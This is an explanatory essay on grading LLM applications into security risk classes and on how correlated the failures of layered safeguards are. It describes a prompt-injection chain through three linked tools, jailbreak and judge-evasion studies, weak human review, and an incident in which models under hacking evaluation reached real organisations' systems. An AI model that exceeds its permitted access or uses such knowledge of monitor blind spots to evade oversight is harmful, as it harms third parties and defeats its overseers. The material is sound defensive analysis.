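IMDA treats an agent's power, which it calls the action-space, separately from its autonomy. A payment agent that waits for approval of every transfer has great power but little autonomy, and the reverse is true of a program that sorts photographs without supervision. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, from most to least: a person reviews every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps such as deleting a database, or observes and perhaps audits the results.

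A designer needs to take particular care when grading the power of an agent that operates a browser and a desktop. The agent can do whatever a person could do with them, so a short list of tools understates its power.

Exposure mainly changes how often attacks succeed, while data, power and reversibility change how much damage a successful attack does. The bot on the public website is more exposed than anything else the company runs, since anyone can type to it, but a successful attacker gets very little. Adding up scores for the five properties would therefore overrate its risk. Meta's Rule of Two avoids scores by using yes-or-no questions about exposure, data and power, but it treats a lunch menu and a payroll file alike if both count as "sensitive".

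### The highest value wins

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) sets the rule US federal agencies use to grade the potential impact of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of their information. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Significant harm to people counts as moderate as long as it involves no loss of life or life-threatening injury.

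An agency first grades each type of information on all three objectives. The system then receives, for each objective, the highest grade of any information in it. For an objective $o$ and information types $t$,

$$I_o(\text{system}) = \max_t I_o(t).$$

*RA-2 Security Categorization*, a copy of the control in NIST's catalogue, applies the same idea to give the whole system a single level.

One of NIST's examples is a control system that distributes electric power to a military installation. Its sensor data needs no confidentiality but rates high for integrity and availability, while its routine administrative data rates low on all three. The system as a whole therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two, and the managers raise confidentiality to moderate because a leak could reveal how the system works. A whole system can never be rated "not applicable", because it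 always has internal settings to protect. The opening-hours bot, for example, has a system prompt and an account with the model's supplier.

The mail assistant might hold correspondence that needs moderate confidentiality, a public catalogue that needs none, and one folder of unreleased product designs that needs high confidentiality. Under the rule, that folder puts the entire assistant in the high class. This seems right, because an attacker would go for the folder, and losing it would be just as serious however many harmless catalogue pages the assistant also held. The company could easily lower the class by removing the assistant's access to the folder.

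The rule has drawbacks, because one sensitive document can mean that a large system needs expensive controls, and many systems end up in the same class. NIST's catalogue allows organisations to subdivide the levels.

A more serious limitation for LLM applications is that NIST categorises a system by its information alone. In a footnote, NIST recognises that the system's programs could have their own category, but assumes for simplicity that the information gives an adequate worst case. That was sensible in 2004, when a program such as payroll software did what its developers wrote. But an agent chooses its own actions, and can do great harm with tools even if it holds no sensitive information.

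### A grid of autonomy and impact

A newer scheme, the LLM Risk Assessment Framework, does grade behaviour. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* for companies that design complex products such as cars. They borrow its four levels of autonomy from the scale for self-driving vehicles. The table applies these levels to the mail assistant.

| Level | Who is in charge | The mail assistant at this level |
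|---|---|---|
| 0, assisted | The person, with help on their own text | Corrects a reply that the user has written |
| 1, guided | The person, who approves each suggestion | Drafts replies for the user to send |
| 2, supervised | The model, while a person monitors it | Answers routine mail while the user watches |
| 3, fully automated | The model, with no oversight | Answers mail overnight |

The grid's other axis is impact, which is low if mistakes have minimal or reversible consequences, medium if they can spread into later work, and high if the model directly influences the product's design or behaviour, or handles sensitive data. Risk rises diagonally across the grid from minimal to high. Minimal-risk applications need only ordinary quality management and a person who checks that the output is plausible. Low-risk applications also need continuous monitoring, and medium-risk applications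 need explicit validation before deployment as well. High-risk applications need comprehensive validation, a fallback if the model fails, a way for people to intervene at any time, and a structured argument that the system is safe.

Otten and colleagues classify a tool that checks engineering requirements and suggests better wording as low risk. It is guided, because the engineer approves every change, and has medium impact, because a bad requirement affects later decisions. A tool that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them is high risk in their classification, because it is fully automated and has high impact. Its users read the answer but can't judge it, so their reading doesn't count as oversight.

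The grid lowers the requirements checker's grade because of human approval, which the highest-value rule in FIPS 199 would not do. Whether the lower grade is justified depends on how good the approval is. In the experiment with Claude Code, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Engineers who review the wording of requirements may well do better, but a company shouldn't assume it. A cautious version of the grid would count an application as guided only if its reviewers regularly catch errors that testers have planted. IMDA recommends similar checks, with regular audits of human oversight and monitoring of how often and how quickly people override the agent.

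The grid also doesn't account for attackers. Otten and colleagues address wrong or misleading output, so the requirements checker remains low risk whether the documents come from co-workers or an unknown supplier. They say that the framework still needs validation.

### Schemes that grade something else

Several well-known schemes use numbered levels that look like risk classes but measure something different.

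AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* has five scopes, which depend on how much of the model and its data the company owns. An employee who uses a public chatbot is in scope 1, an application built on another company's model is in scope 3, and a model that the company trained from scratch is in scope 5. In scopes 1 and 2, the company mostly has to study contracts and the supplier's safeguards. From scope 3 upwards, it has to do its own threat modelling for the application. A company whose agent pays invoices using a bought model is in scope 3, although it could lose far more money in an afternoon than a scope 5 company that trained its own model for slow-motion video.

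In its 2026 AI Security Framework, AWS instead asks what the application does. AI that answers needs access control, data protection, content filters and monitoring. AI that connects to company data also needs classified data, fine-grained permissions and checks on output. AI that acts needs all of these plus its own identity, minimal privileges, human approval and behavioural monitoring. The controls accumulate, so a company that begins with an agent can't skip the earlier ones. This is easy to apply, but the order isn't always an order of harm. A tool that only answers questions about drug doses can do worse things than one that books meeting rooms. (AWS also sells products for every category in the framework.)

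GovTech grades controls rather than applications. Level 0 controls are "cardinal" and nobody may waive them, level 1 controls are standard and teams may adapt them sensibly, and level 2 controls are good practice, especially for high-risk systems. Each control is listed under at least one of 46 risks, many of which come from a particular capability. For example, an agent that searches the web could open a malicious page. The controls for this risk include two cardinal ones, using a structured search interface instead of raw web pages and filtering input, and a standard one, preferring verified sites. An agent without web access doesn't have this risk and can ignore all three. Much of the variation in controls between applications therefore comes from their capabilities, without anyone having to assign a risk class.

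Singapore's other guidance is less mechanical. IMDA tells organisations to assess what an agent can do, how reversible its actions are and how autonomous it is, then limit its tools and choose which steps need human approval. The May 2026 version added the system's complexity and its use of third-party products to these factors. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) has also published an addendum on agents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). The consultation version was voluntary and included worked examples such as coding assistants and fraud detection, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Agency opened consultation on addendum to guidelines and companion guide*.

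NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls tailored from a general baseline to a particular use. The proposed uses include a generative assistant, a single agent and a group of agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offers a detailed outline only for predictive AI, released in January 2026. (The project took this name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) An agency that wants to deploy an agent still has to do most of the tailoring itself.

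| Scheme | What determines the grade | What the grade changes |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199, from NIST | The worst effect of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability | The set of controls an agency starts from |
| LLM Risk Assessment Framework, from Otten and colleagues | Autonomy and impact | Validation, oversight and fallback |
| Scoping matrix, from AWS | Ownership of the model and its data | Which duties the company has and which its supplier has |
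| AI Security Framework, from AWS | Whether the application answers, connects or acts | How many groups of controls it needs |
| Control levels, from GovTech | How essential the control is | Whether a team may adapt or omit it |
| Agent framework, from IMDA | Scope of action, reversibility, autonomy and other factors | Limits on tools and the points where a person approves |
| Planned overlays, from NIST | The kind of AI system | The tailored set of controls |

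An application's legal risk category can differ from its security risk class, so a company should assess the two separately. The EU AI Act bases duties mainly on an application's purpose, and treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because it could harm the applicants' rights. Such a tool might be unable to take actions and hold only a few files, which would put it in a modest security class. The mail assistant can leak a company's secrets but would not normally count as high-risk under the Act.

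### Four applications

The next table grades four applications on the five properties. The production agent is a program that maintains the servers and databases behind a company's live services.

| | Public question bot | Internal document search | Mail assistant | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public product information | Internal documents, some confidential | Mail and internal documents | Customer data and system settings |
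| Untrusted content | Anything a visitor types | Pages that any employee can edit | Any stranger's email | Error logs and bug reports, which may contain outsiders' text |
| Power to act | None | Reads documents, with no route out of the company | Sends mail | Installs software and alters databases |
| Autonomy | Visitors receive its answers unchecked | An employee reads each answer | Sends routine replies, asks about risky ones | Carries out whole repairs, asks about the riskiest steps |
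| Reversibility | Staff can correct an answer, but a customer may have acted on it | A colleague can't unread a document | Nobody can recall a sent message | Software can return to an earlier version, but deleted data needs a backup |
| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bot is in class 1 because its worst plausible failure is an embarrassing or wrong answer. The same software would belong in a much higher class if it advised on drug doses. The search tool is in class 2 because a failure would show employees papers they shouldn't see, but wouldn't send them to a competitor. The mail assistant combines text from strangers, confidential documents and a way to send data out. The production agent could stop the business altogether, and a single mistake could affect every customer at once.

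Other schemes would group these applications differently. If all four run on a bought model, the scoping matrix puts them all in scope 3. AWS's newer framework separates the first two but puts the mail assistant and the production agent together, because both take actions. FIPS 199 could give the search tool and the mail assistant the same level, since they read the same documents and the standard has no criterion for whether an application can send them anywhere. A company that adopts one of these schemes should check which of its applications are grouped together and whether it wants to protect them equally.

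### Controls for each class

The following table is an illustration, not a standard. Each class includes the controls in the rows above it unless its own row replaces them.

| Class | Preventive | Detective | Responsive | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: public question bot | Filters on input and output, no external images, a limit on messages per visitor | Stored conversations, a weekly sample for staff to read, a button for complaints | Code replaces the bot with a page of fixed answers | Staff correct the product information and rerun a set of test questions |
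| 2: internal document search | Code checks the user's permissions before the search and again when a document opens | An alert on unusually many documents, a decoy file | Code suspends the session, and the analyst on duty can revoke access | Staff repair access lists and rebuild the affected part of the index |
| 3: mail assistant | A default-deny gate, a list of permitted destinations, approval for sensitive messages, a ten-minute delay | Origin labels on every tool call, alerts that reach an analyst within minutes | Code cancels queued messages, and staff quarantine copies of the hostile email | Staff remove everything derived from the email and add the attack to the regression tests |
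| 4: production agent | A trial on a copy of the system, permission for one change at a time, two engineers to approve any deletion | A separate program that compares each change with the approved plan | An automatic return to the last working version, a shutdown switch outside the agent's reach | Restoration from backups the agent can't reach, an independent review before it resumes work |

One developer could set up all the class 1 controls in a few days. Class 4 requires a duplicate system and engineers on call at night, which only makes sense for an application that can do very expensive damage.

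The risk class determines how strong the protection should be, but teams can't choose every control by class alone. For example, the production agent would inherit the ten-minute delay from class 3, but for an agent that repairs outages, a delay could do more harm than an attack. The trial on a copy replaces that delay. A team that leaves out a control because it doesn't suit the application should have to name another that does the same job.

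### When the company should not deploy

For some uses, no set of controls is good enough. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, IMDA makes risk assessment the first step in deciding whether a use is suitable for an agent. GovTech allows its register to include a new risk even if nobody knows an effective control for it, and a team facing such a risk has to decide whether to accept it. David C also acknowledges in an NCSC post that a task may not suit an LLM.

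An agent that reads invoices from strangers' emails and pays them immediately, with no upper limit, is exposed to fraud because anyone can send an invoice, the payments are hard to recover, and a fraudster whose attempt fails loses nothing by trying again. If a person had to approve every payment, the agent would be safe enough, but it would save the accounts department little work. A company should not deploy an application if the controls it needs would remove the reason for having it.

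A smaller version of the application is usually acceptable. The agent could match invoices to existing orders and prepare payments for a person to release, or pay only known suppliers up to €200. Otten and colleagues make a similar suggestion for the legal tool, which could return to use with a lawyer who checks its conclusions. This is one of the better reasons for a designer to grade early, because dropping a tool to reach a lower class takes almost no work before anyone has written the code.

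### One baseline for everyone

Some practitioners would rather give every application the same basic protection. Germany's BSI has published a guide to attacks that manipulate a running model, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. The guide contains a checklist, and Hussain, in *BSI*, a blog post for a German cloud company, reports that the agency suggests a baseline as the starting point. He names three of its measures:

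- minimising the actions the model can trigger to those the use case needs;
- labelling what the model generates and making the basis for its decisions traceable;
- structuring prompts so that instructions are clearly separate from data.

A baseline has several advantages over risk classes. Nobody has to decide whether an application is moderate or high risk, and a team in a hurry can't argue that its project belongs in a lower class. A small company without security staff can follow a checklist. The measures are also cheap, at least in a new application. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), which carries the guide's abstract, describes the checklist's basic countermeasures as a significant improvement in security.

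The first measure also sets different limits for different applications without anyone having to grade their risk. A public bot needs no tools, so it gets none, while the mail assistant gets permission to send mail but not to delete it.

But even the minimum set of actions that a production agent needs is enough to take down the company's services. The company still has to decide how quickly someone should see an alert, whether two engineers should approve a deletion and where to keep the backups. If it used the same controls for every application, it would either spend far too much on chatbots, by choosing those of class 4, or leave its databases badly exposed, by choosing those of class 1.

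The BSI doesn't claim that a baseline is enough. Hussain reports that the choice of measures depends on the use case, the available resources and the risk the organisation accepts, and according to the abstract, the measures' practical value varies greatly from case to case. A baseline is better used as a minimum, with the application's risk class determining which controls to add. GovTech's cardinal controls already work roughly this way.

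### How classes go out of date

An application's risk class can become outdated when the application changes. Suppose a developer spends an hour adding a button that lets the model in the internal search tool share a document by link. The tool can now send confidential papers outside the company, but the inventory still lists it in class 2, so it has no gate and no list of permitted destinations. IMDA recommends formal change management because small changes can have an outsized effect as systems become more complex.

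An application can also become more dangerous even if its tools stay the same, because a more capable model may use them in ways the previous one did not. AWS warns that a single security review at launch is not enough for systems that adapt over time.

Links between applications are harder to notice. Imagine three, each in a low class:

1. A summariser reads mail from outsiders and saves its summaries in a shared folder. It can't see any internal documents.
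2. A search assistant answers employees' questions from internal documents and from the shared folder, and posts the answers on an internal page. It never deals with outsiders.
3. A publishing tool copies new items from that page to a news site for customers. It has no access to anything confidential beyond the page.

A hostile instruction in an email could survive in a summary, influence an answer and carry a confidential paragraph to the public site. Together the three have everything that makes the mail assistant dangerous, but no gate. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of things that two applications can do, then

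$$\text{class}(A \cup B) \geq \max\big(\text{class}(A), \text{class}(B)\big),$$

and the combined class can be strictly higher. The highest-value rule is therefore safe for mixing documents in one system, but it can underrate a chain of programs. GovTech lists such composite risks, which arise when two or more capabilities interact, among the common sources of risk that remain after a team has applied its controls.

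### A test environment that wasn't sealed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which people misjudged what a system could reach. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in artificial environments with fictional companies, and an outside partner, Irregular, supplies some of these environments. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left some environments connected to the internet, although the prompts stated that the models had no internet access. The models then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

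Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. The incidents involved six runs, and the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The danger in Anthropic's test environment came from what the models could do and which systems they could reach. Anthropic writes that an environment containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", and FIPS 199 would support that impression, since the information in the environment has no value. But the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic says that running models this way is safe only if the environment is properly contained, and that the usual safeguards would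 have blocked the behaviour.

The case is extreme because these models, unlike a mail assistant, had instructions to break into systems. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. But companies make the same kind of assumption about ordinary applications. They often assign a low risk class because an application "only runs on the internal network", and somebody has to test whether that's true. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

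### Reclassifying on every change

Advocates of grading propose to keep classes up to date by making grading part of the release process. The team keeps a file that lists the application's tools, data sources, destinations, approval rules and model version. Before each release, code compares the current list with the last one graded. If they differ, the release waits for a new grade. The search tool's share button would appear in the list as a new tool with an outside destination, and the developer would learn the same afternoon that the search tool now needs class 3 controls.

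Most releases change only wording or appearance, so the check would rarely delay them. New model versions are harder to handle, because suppliers release them often and a full reassessment takes time. A team could rerun its attack tests automatically and ask for a new grade only if the results get worse.

The comparison works only for changes that show up in the file. If an application gets its tools from another company's server, that company can add a function without changing the file. Code should therefore refuse any tool that isn't on the graded list, just as an action gate refuses unknown calls. For chains of applications, the company needs a map of which programs read each other's output. AWS recommends a central registry of agents and tool servers, which could also record these links. The company can then grade a chain as one application, or cut the link that makes it dangerous. In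 the example, having a person approve each item before it goes on the news site would be enough to cut the link, provided that they read the item.

The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies advise organisations to start with lower-risk tasks and to expand an agent's autonomy only as its controls mature, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. For example, a new mail assistant could spend its first months in class 2 as a drafting tool, and get permission to send only after the gate and the alerts have worked in practice.

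Varying controls by risk class helps little if the people who want to launch an application also choose its class. They know the application best, but they have a deadline and a strong incentive to describe a risky change, such as adding a share button, as minor. Someone outside the team should confirm the class and, if it depends on isolation, test that isolation by trying to reach the internet from inside the application.

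## Do the layers fail independently?

Moving the mail assistant up a risk class adds controls, and a new control helps only if it stops attacks that the existing ones miss. The multiplication argument for stacking filters assumes that when one filter misses an attack, the next is no more likely to miss it. Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption on layered safeguards, and in both, many of the layers missed the same attacks.

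For two layers that see the same input and have miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of attacks that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If both miss rates are 10%, the second term is $0.09r$. The joint miss rate is then 1% at $r = 0$ and 4.6% at $r = 0.4$. So even at a correlation of 0.4 the second filter stops more than half of what the first lets through, but a designer who simply multiplied the rates would see over four times as many leaks as expected.

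A weaker layer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the first filter misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second filter that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.4 to the first, gives a joint miss rate of 4.6%. Adding one that misses 20% but fails independently gives 2%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same argument about methods of training safe models. In its example, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

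### Common causes

Reliability engineers dealt with this problem long before language models existed. A power station may have two emergency pumps in case one breaks down, but a technician who fits the wrong seal to both disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that have a high potential to fail together, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. When its staff assess a fault, they adjust the probability that it affected the other components in the group. The NRC says this possibility often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

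The beta-factor model, a standard model of dependent failures, attributes a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures to shared causes. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and $\beta = 0.1$, shared causes defeat both filters on 1% of attacks, and independent failures coincide on about another 0.8%, for a total of 1.8%. A third filter would reduce the total to about 1.1%, but no number of similar filters could bring it below 1%.

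Software failures can have common causes too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification, and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the mail assistant, two guard models built on the same base model are an obvious example. Deterministic controls can also share a cause of failure, though less obviously. If the action gate and the outbound allowlist both read the company's register of suppliers, one false entry gets an attacker past both.

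### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the more relevant of the two studies for an application with tools. Yang collected 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as commands that delete a database or expose a password. Of these, 560 were harmful enough to block, 379 were harmless, and the rest called only for a warning. Yang ran each action through five layers. One was a set of 174 rules that search each action's text for patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

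The table shows two of the pairs. An action that a layer sent to a human for review counts here as caught.

| Pair | Harmful actions each missed alone | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, measured | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | about 8 of 560 | 7 of 560 | 2.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | about 6 of 560 | 29 of 560 | 1.32 |

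The rules and the judge together missed close to 1.4%, the rate expected if they failed independently. The two judges together missed 5.2%, against an expected 1.1%. By the formula above, the correlation between the two judges' misses is about 0.43.

The last column is Yang's own measure. It gives the number of independent layers, all equally good, that would produce the measured joint miss rate:

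$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the rules and Opus, $g = \sqrt{0.134 \times 0.105} \approx 0.119$ and the joint rate is $7/560 = 0.0125$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} \approx 2.06.$$

A value slightly above 2 means the two judges missed the same action slightly less often than they would if their misses were independent. For Haiku and Opus, $g$ is 0.105 and the joint rate is $29/560 \approx 0.052$, which gives 1.32. A company paying for both would get about as much protection as one and a third independent judges would provide.

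The lowest possible value is 1 only if the layers are equally accurate. If one is much more accurate than the other, the value stays well above 1 even when the weaker layer also misses everything the better one misses. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result. For the two pairs in the table, it is 1.06 and 1.00.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. The rules paired with any one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13 layers, while any two judges together were worth 1.21 to 1.57. Using judges from different suppliers made little difference. A DeepSeek judge paired with any of the other judges was worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers on the two of three collections of actions where it was tested.

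Larger panels of judges show similar overlap on other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Kohli uses a different measure from Yang's, a formula from survey statistics that converts $k$ correlated voters into

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

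independent ones, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 2.18, and at that correlation it can't exceed about 2.6 however many judges join. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges carried only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. These panels decide by majority vote, unlike a stack in which any layer can block, so the figures don't transfer directly. But they make it less likely that the overlap between Yang's judges is peculiar to his test cases.

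### What a layer adds to the others

Suppliers usually report how accurate a layer is by itself. To find out whether this predicts its value in a stack, Yang took all four possible stacks of three judges and counted the harmful actions that an extra layer blocked after all three judges had failed to. The rules blocked 86 and a fourth judge 22. (These are totals over the four stacks, so the same action can count more than once.)

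Adding a pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but did not improve any of the stacks, because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but it blocked nine that the judges had missed.

A layer that fails independently still has to be reasonably effective. In one of the collections, which covers cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, the ordinary rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. Even if these rules fail independently of the judge, they will miss about half of the harmful actions that the judge misses.

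#### Escalation to a human

An unsure judge can escalate an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions, more than any other layer. If escalation counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions, the fewest of the four judges. If only blocking counts, it missed 9.8%, only slightly fewer than Opus at 10.9%. Counting escalations, GPT-5.5 caught 21 harmful actions that all three Claude models missed, but it blocked only 13 of them and escalated the other 8.

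Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether escalation counted as a catch. Each time, counting it as a catch favoured the judge that escalated most. Yang's experiment had no human reviewers, so we can't tell from the data which way of counting is right.

For the mail assistant, the answer depends on how carefully the reviewers read. In Anthropic's test, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would stop about 6 of the 47 escalated actions. Reviewers who see only a few escalations a day may do much better, but a company should measure their rate before it counts every escalation as a success.

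#### How far to trust the result

Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. The study detected no correlation between them but had too few joint misses to rule out a moderate one, and a planned test failed to establish independence. The rules and all three collections also come from Yang's project, AgentTrust, and the team had added rules after seeing failures on the largest collection.

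Every layer missed most of the risky shell commands from another research team. When rules were paired with a judge, their failures were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The split between rules and judges remained but was much smaller.

No attacker adapted to the layers, either. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and Yang warns against treating a value near 2 as protection against such an attack.

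### Seven safeguards around a chat model

The second study did use attackers who knew the defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, and tried to get it to comply with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were:

- two filters that look for unusual text;
- a guard model;
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal states;
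- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a program that scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the responses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who discuss independence tend to confuse three questions:

1. Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
2. Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
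3. How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled stack?

The correlation formula applies only to the second question. The answers can differ because an attacker might get one prompt past a text filter with fluent prose and another past a guard model with a clever disguise, while neither prompt gets past both. In a real stack, a safeguard can also change the text that later ones receive, so even complete answers to the first two questions don't settle the third.

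Some of the safeguards were almost perfectly correlated because they rarely changed the model's response. One filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on 800 shared attack prompts because neither blocked any of them. Four of the seven safeguards almost always passed on the response the unprotected model would have given. Correlations between safeguards are hard to interpret unless the test also includes the model without them.

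#### The assembled stack

Without any safeguards, the main attack succeeded on 74% of requests. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, so a stack containing it left too few successes to compare with a prediction. The researchers therefore also tested a stack of the other six safeguards.

When the six safeguards were attacked separately, 47.3% of requests got past every one, and this was the predicted success rate for attacks on the assembled stack. The actual rate was 57.3%. The strongest safeguard alone let through 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by only about seven percentage points. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone.

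Multiplying the six attack success rates would give about 14%, far below the prediction of 47.3%. The product is too low because the attack fails on about a quarter of requests even with no safeguards, and multiplying counts this failure six times. With this method, a useless filter would seem to stop a quarter of attacks. A company can avoid this mistake by comparing each layer with the unprotected application.

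#### Refusals of harmless requests

The full stack of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, while the model alone refused 8. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard, so the full stack refused another 23 that no single safeguard had. Two of the safeguards change the model's prompt, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between layers.

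When any layer can block a request, false alarms do less damage if they are correlated, because the layers then wrongly block many of the same harmless requests. The separate refusals did overlap, giving 60 instead of the 81 expected under independence, but the interactions cancelled this benefit.

These exact figures are a poor guide to a current product. Both models in the study, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, date from 2023, and the researchers tested only single-message jailbreaks, without tools or prompt injection. Alotaibi and Ahmed also stress that their results depend on the type of attack. The prediction was still too low for both models. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, against a predicted 1.3%.

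### When some attacks are simply harder

Two filters can fail together even if they have no flaw in common. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically that differences in difficulty between cases are enough. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a filter misses attack $x$, and suppose that two filters with the same $\theta$ err independently on any given attack. Over all attacks,

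$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the usual product of the miss rates. The second grows as the attacks become more unequal.

For example, suppose a fifth of hostile emails are skilfully written, and each filter misses 46% of these and 1% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% overall, and the two filters both miss the same $0.2 \times 0.46^2 + 0.8 \times 0.01^2$, or about 4.2%, of all hostile emails. The correlation between their misses is 0.36, close to what researchers find between judges, and it arises only because skilfully written emails are harder for both filters to catch.

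Alotaibi and Ahmed found strong evidence of this effect. They ran the same attack on the unprotected model several times and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. Pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, so no pair clearly exceeded what the attack produced by itself. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation between pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. On this estimate, difficulty explained 71% of the association, compared with 34% on Llama-2.

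In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how he counted escalations and which other layers he used to measure difficulty. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure difficulty differently. Kohli treats a question as difficult if 100 human annotators disagreed about it, whereas Yang treats an action as difficult if other layers miss it. Language models may well share a weakness on questions that people find easy. Kohli's method would count the resulting errors as unexplained shared error, while Yang's could attribute some of them to difficulty. The studies therefore can't establish how much of the overlap comes from hard cases and how much from similar models.

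If skilfully written emails fool every model that reads them, adding another such model will help little, whether the fault lies in the emails or the models. A second layer is more promising if it doesn't depend on how well the email is written. An outbound allowlist checks where data is being sent, so a persuasive email is no more likely to get past it than a clumsy one. It will still have hard cases, such as an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's account.

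### Layering without reliable probabilities

Some engineers would add layers without knowing how often they fail together. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, start from the usual calculation of risk,

$$R = \sum_i f_i c_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how often an event $i$ happens in a year and $c_i$ is the harm each time. Someone has to list all the events and estimate both numbers for each. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for LLM applications, which are new, complicated and exposed to attackers who change their methods. They instead recommend strategies from nuclear engineering and other fields that don't depend on good estimates.

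Lift builders, for example, add a safety margin so that the lift can also carry loads they didn't expect. For LLM applications, Gutfraind and Bier suggest using several different kinds of filter against data theft, and switching to a safe state, such as handing over to a person, when something unusual happens.

This is a good argument for having more than one kind of protection. It would be unwise for a company to rely entirely on a guard model or an action gate, even if it doesn't know how correlated their failures are. But the argument doesn't support any particular number of layers, and a supplier who uses it can't also claim that three 90% filters stop 99.9% of attacks.

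Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The 23 extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack are a harmless version of the same problem. Gutfraind and Bier also expect engineers to shift towards probabilities as more data becomes available.

### Choosing layers and testing the stack

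Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways, then measuring how well they work together. For the mail assistant, a designer could start by listing what each control depends on. A guard model depends on recognising a hostile email, an action gate on accurate rules and labels, and an approval prompt on a person's attention. Two controls that depend on the same thing are a poor combination, even if one is a model and the other is ordinary code.

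On this evidence, a company with one good guard model should usually add a gate before it buys a second guard. A second guard can still help. Haiku and Opus together missed half as many harmful actions as either did alone, and in *Gandalf the Red* each of the three defences stopped some attacks that the others missed. But a second guard also adds cost and false alarms, so a buyer should ask how many attacks it stops that the current stack lets through.

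A better test would use current models in a working assistant, with hostile emails mixed into ordinary mail. Every layer should record its decision on every case, including cases that an earlier layer blocked. Otherwise the later layers' records would cover only the attacks that got past the earlier layers, and the testers couldn't calculate the correlation between the layers' failures. The testers would then run the whole stack, the application without any safeguards, and the stack with each layer removed in turn.

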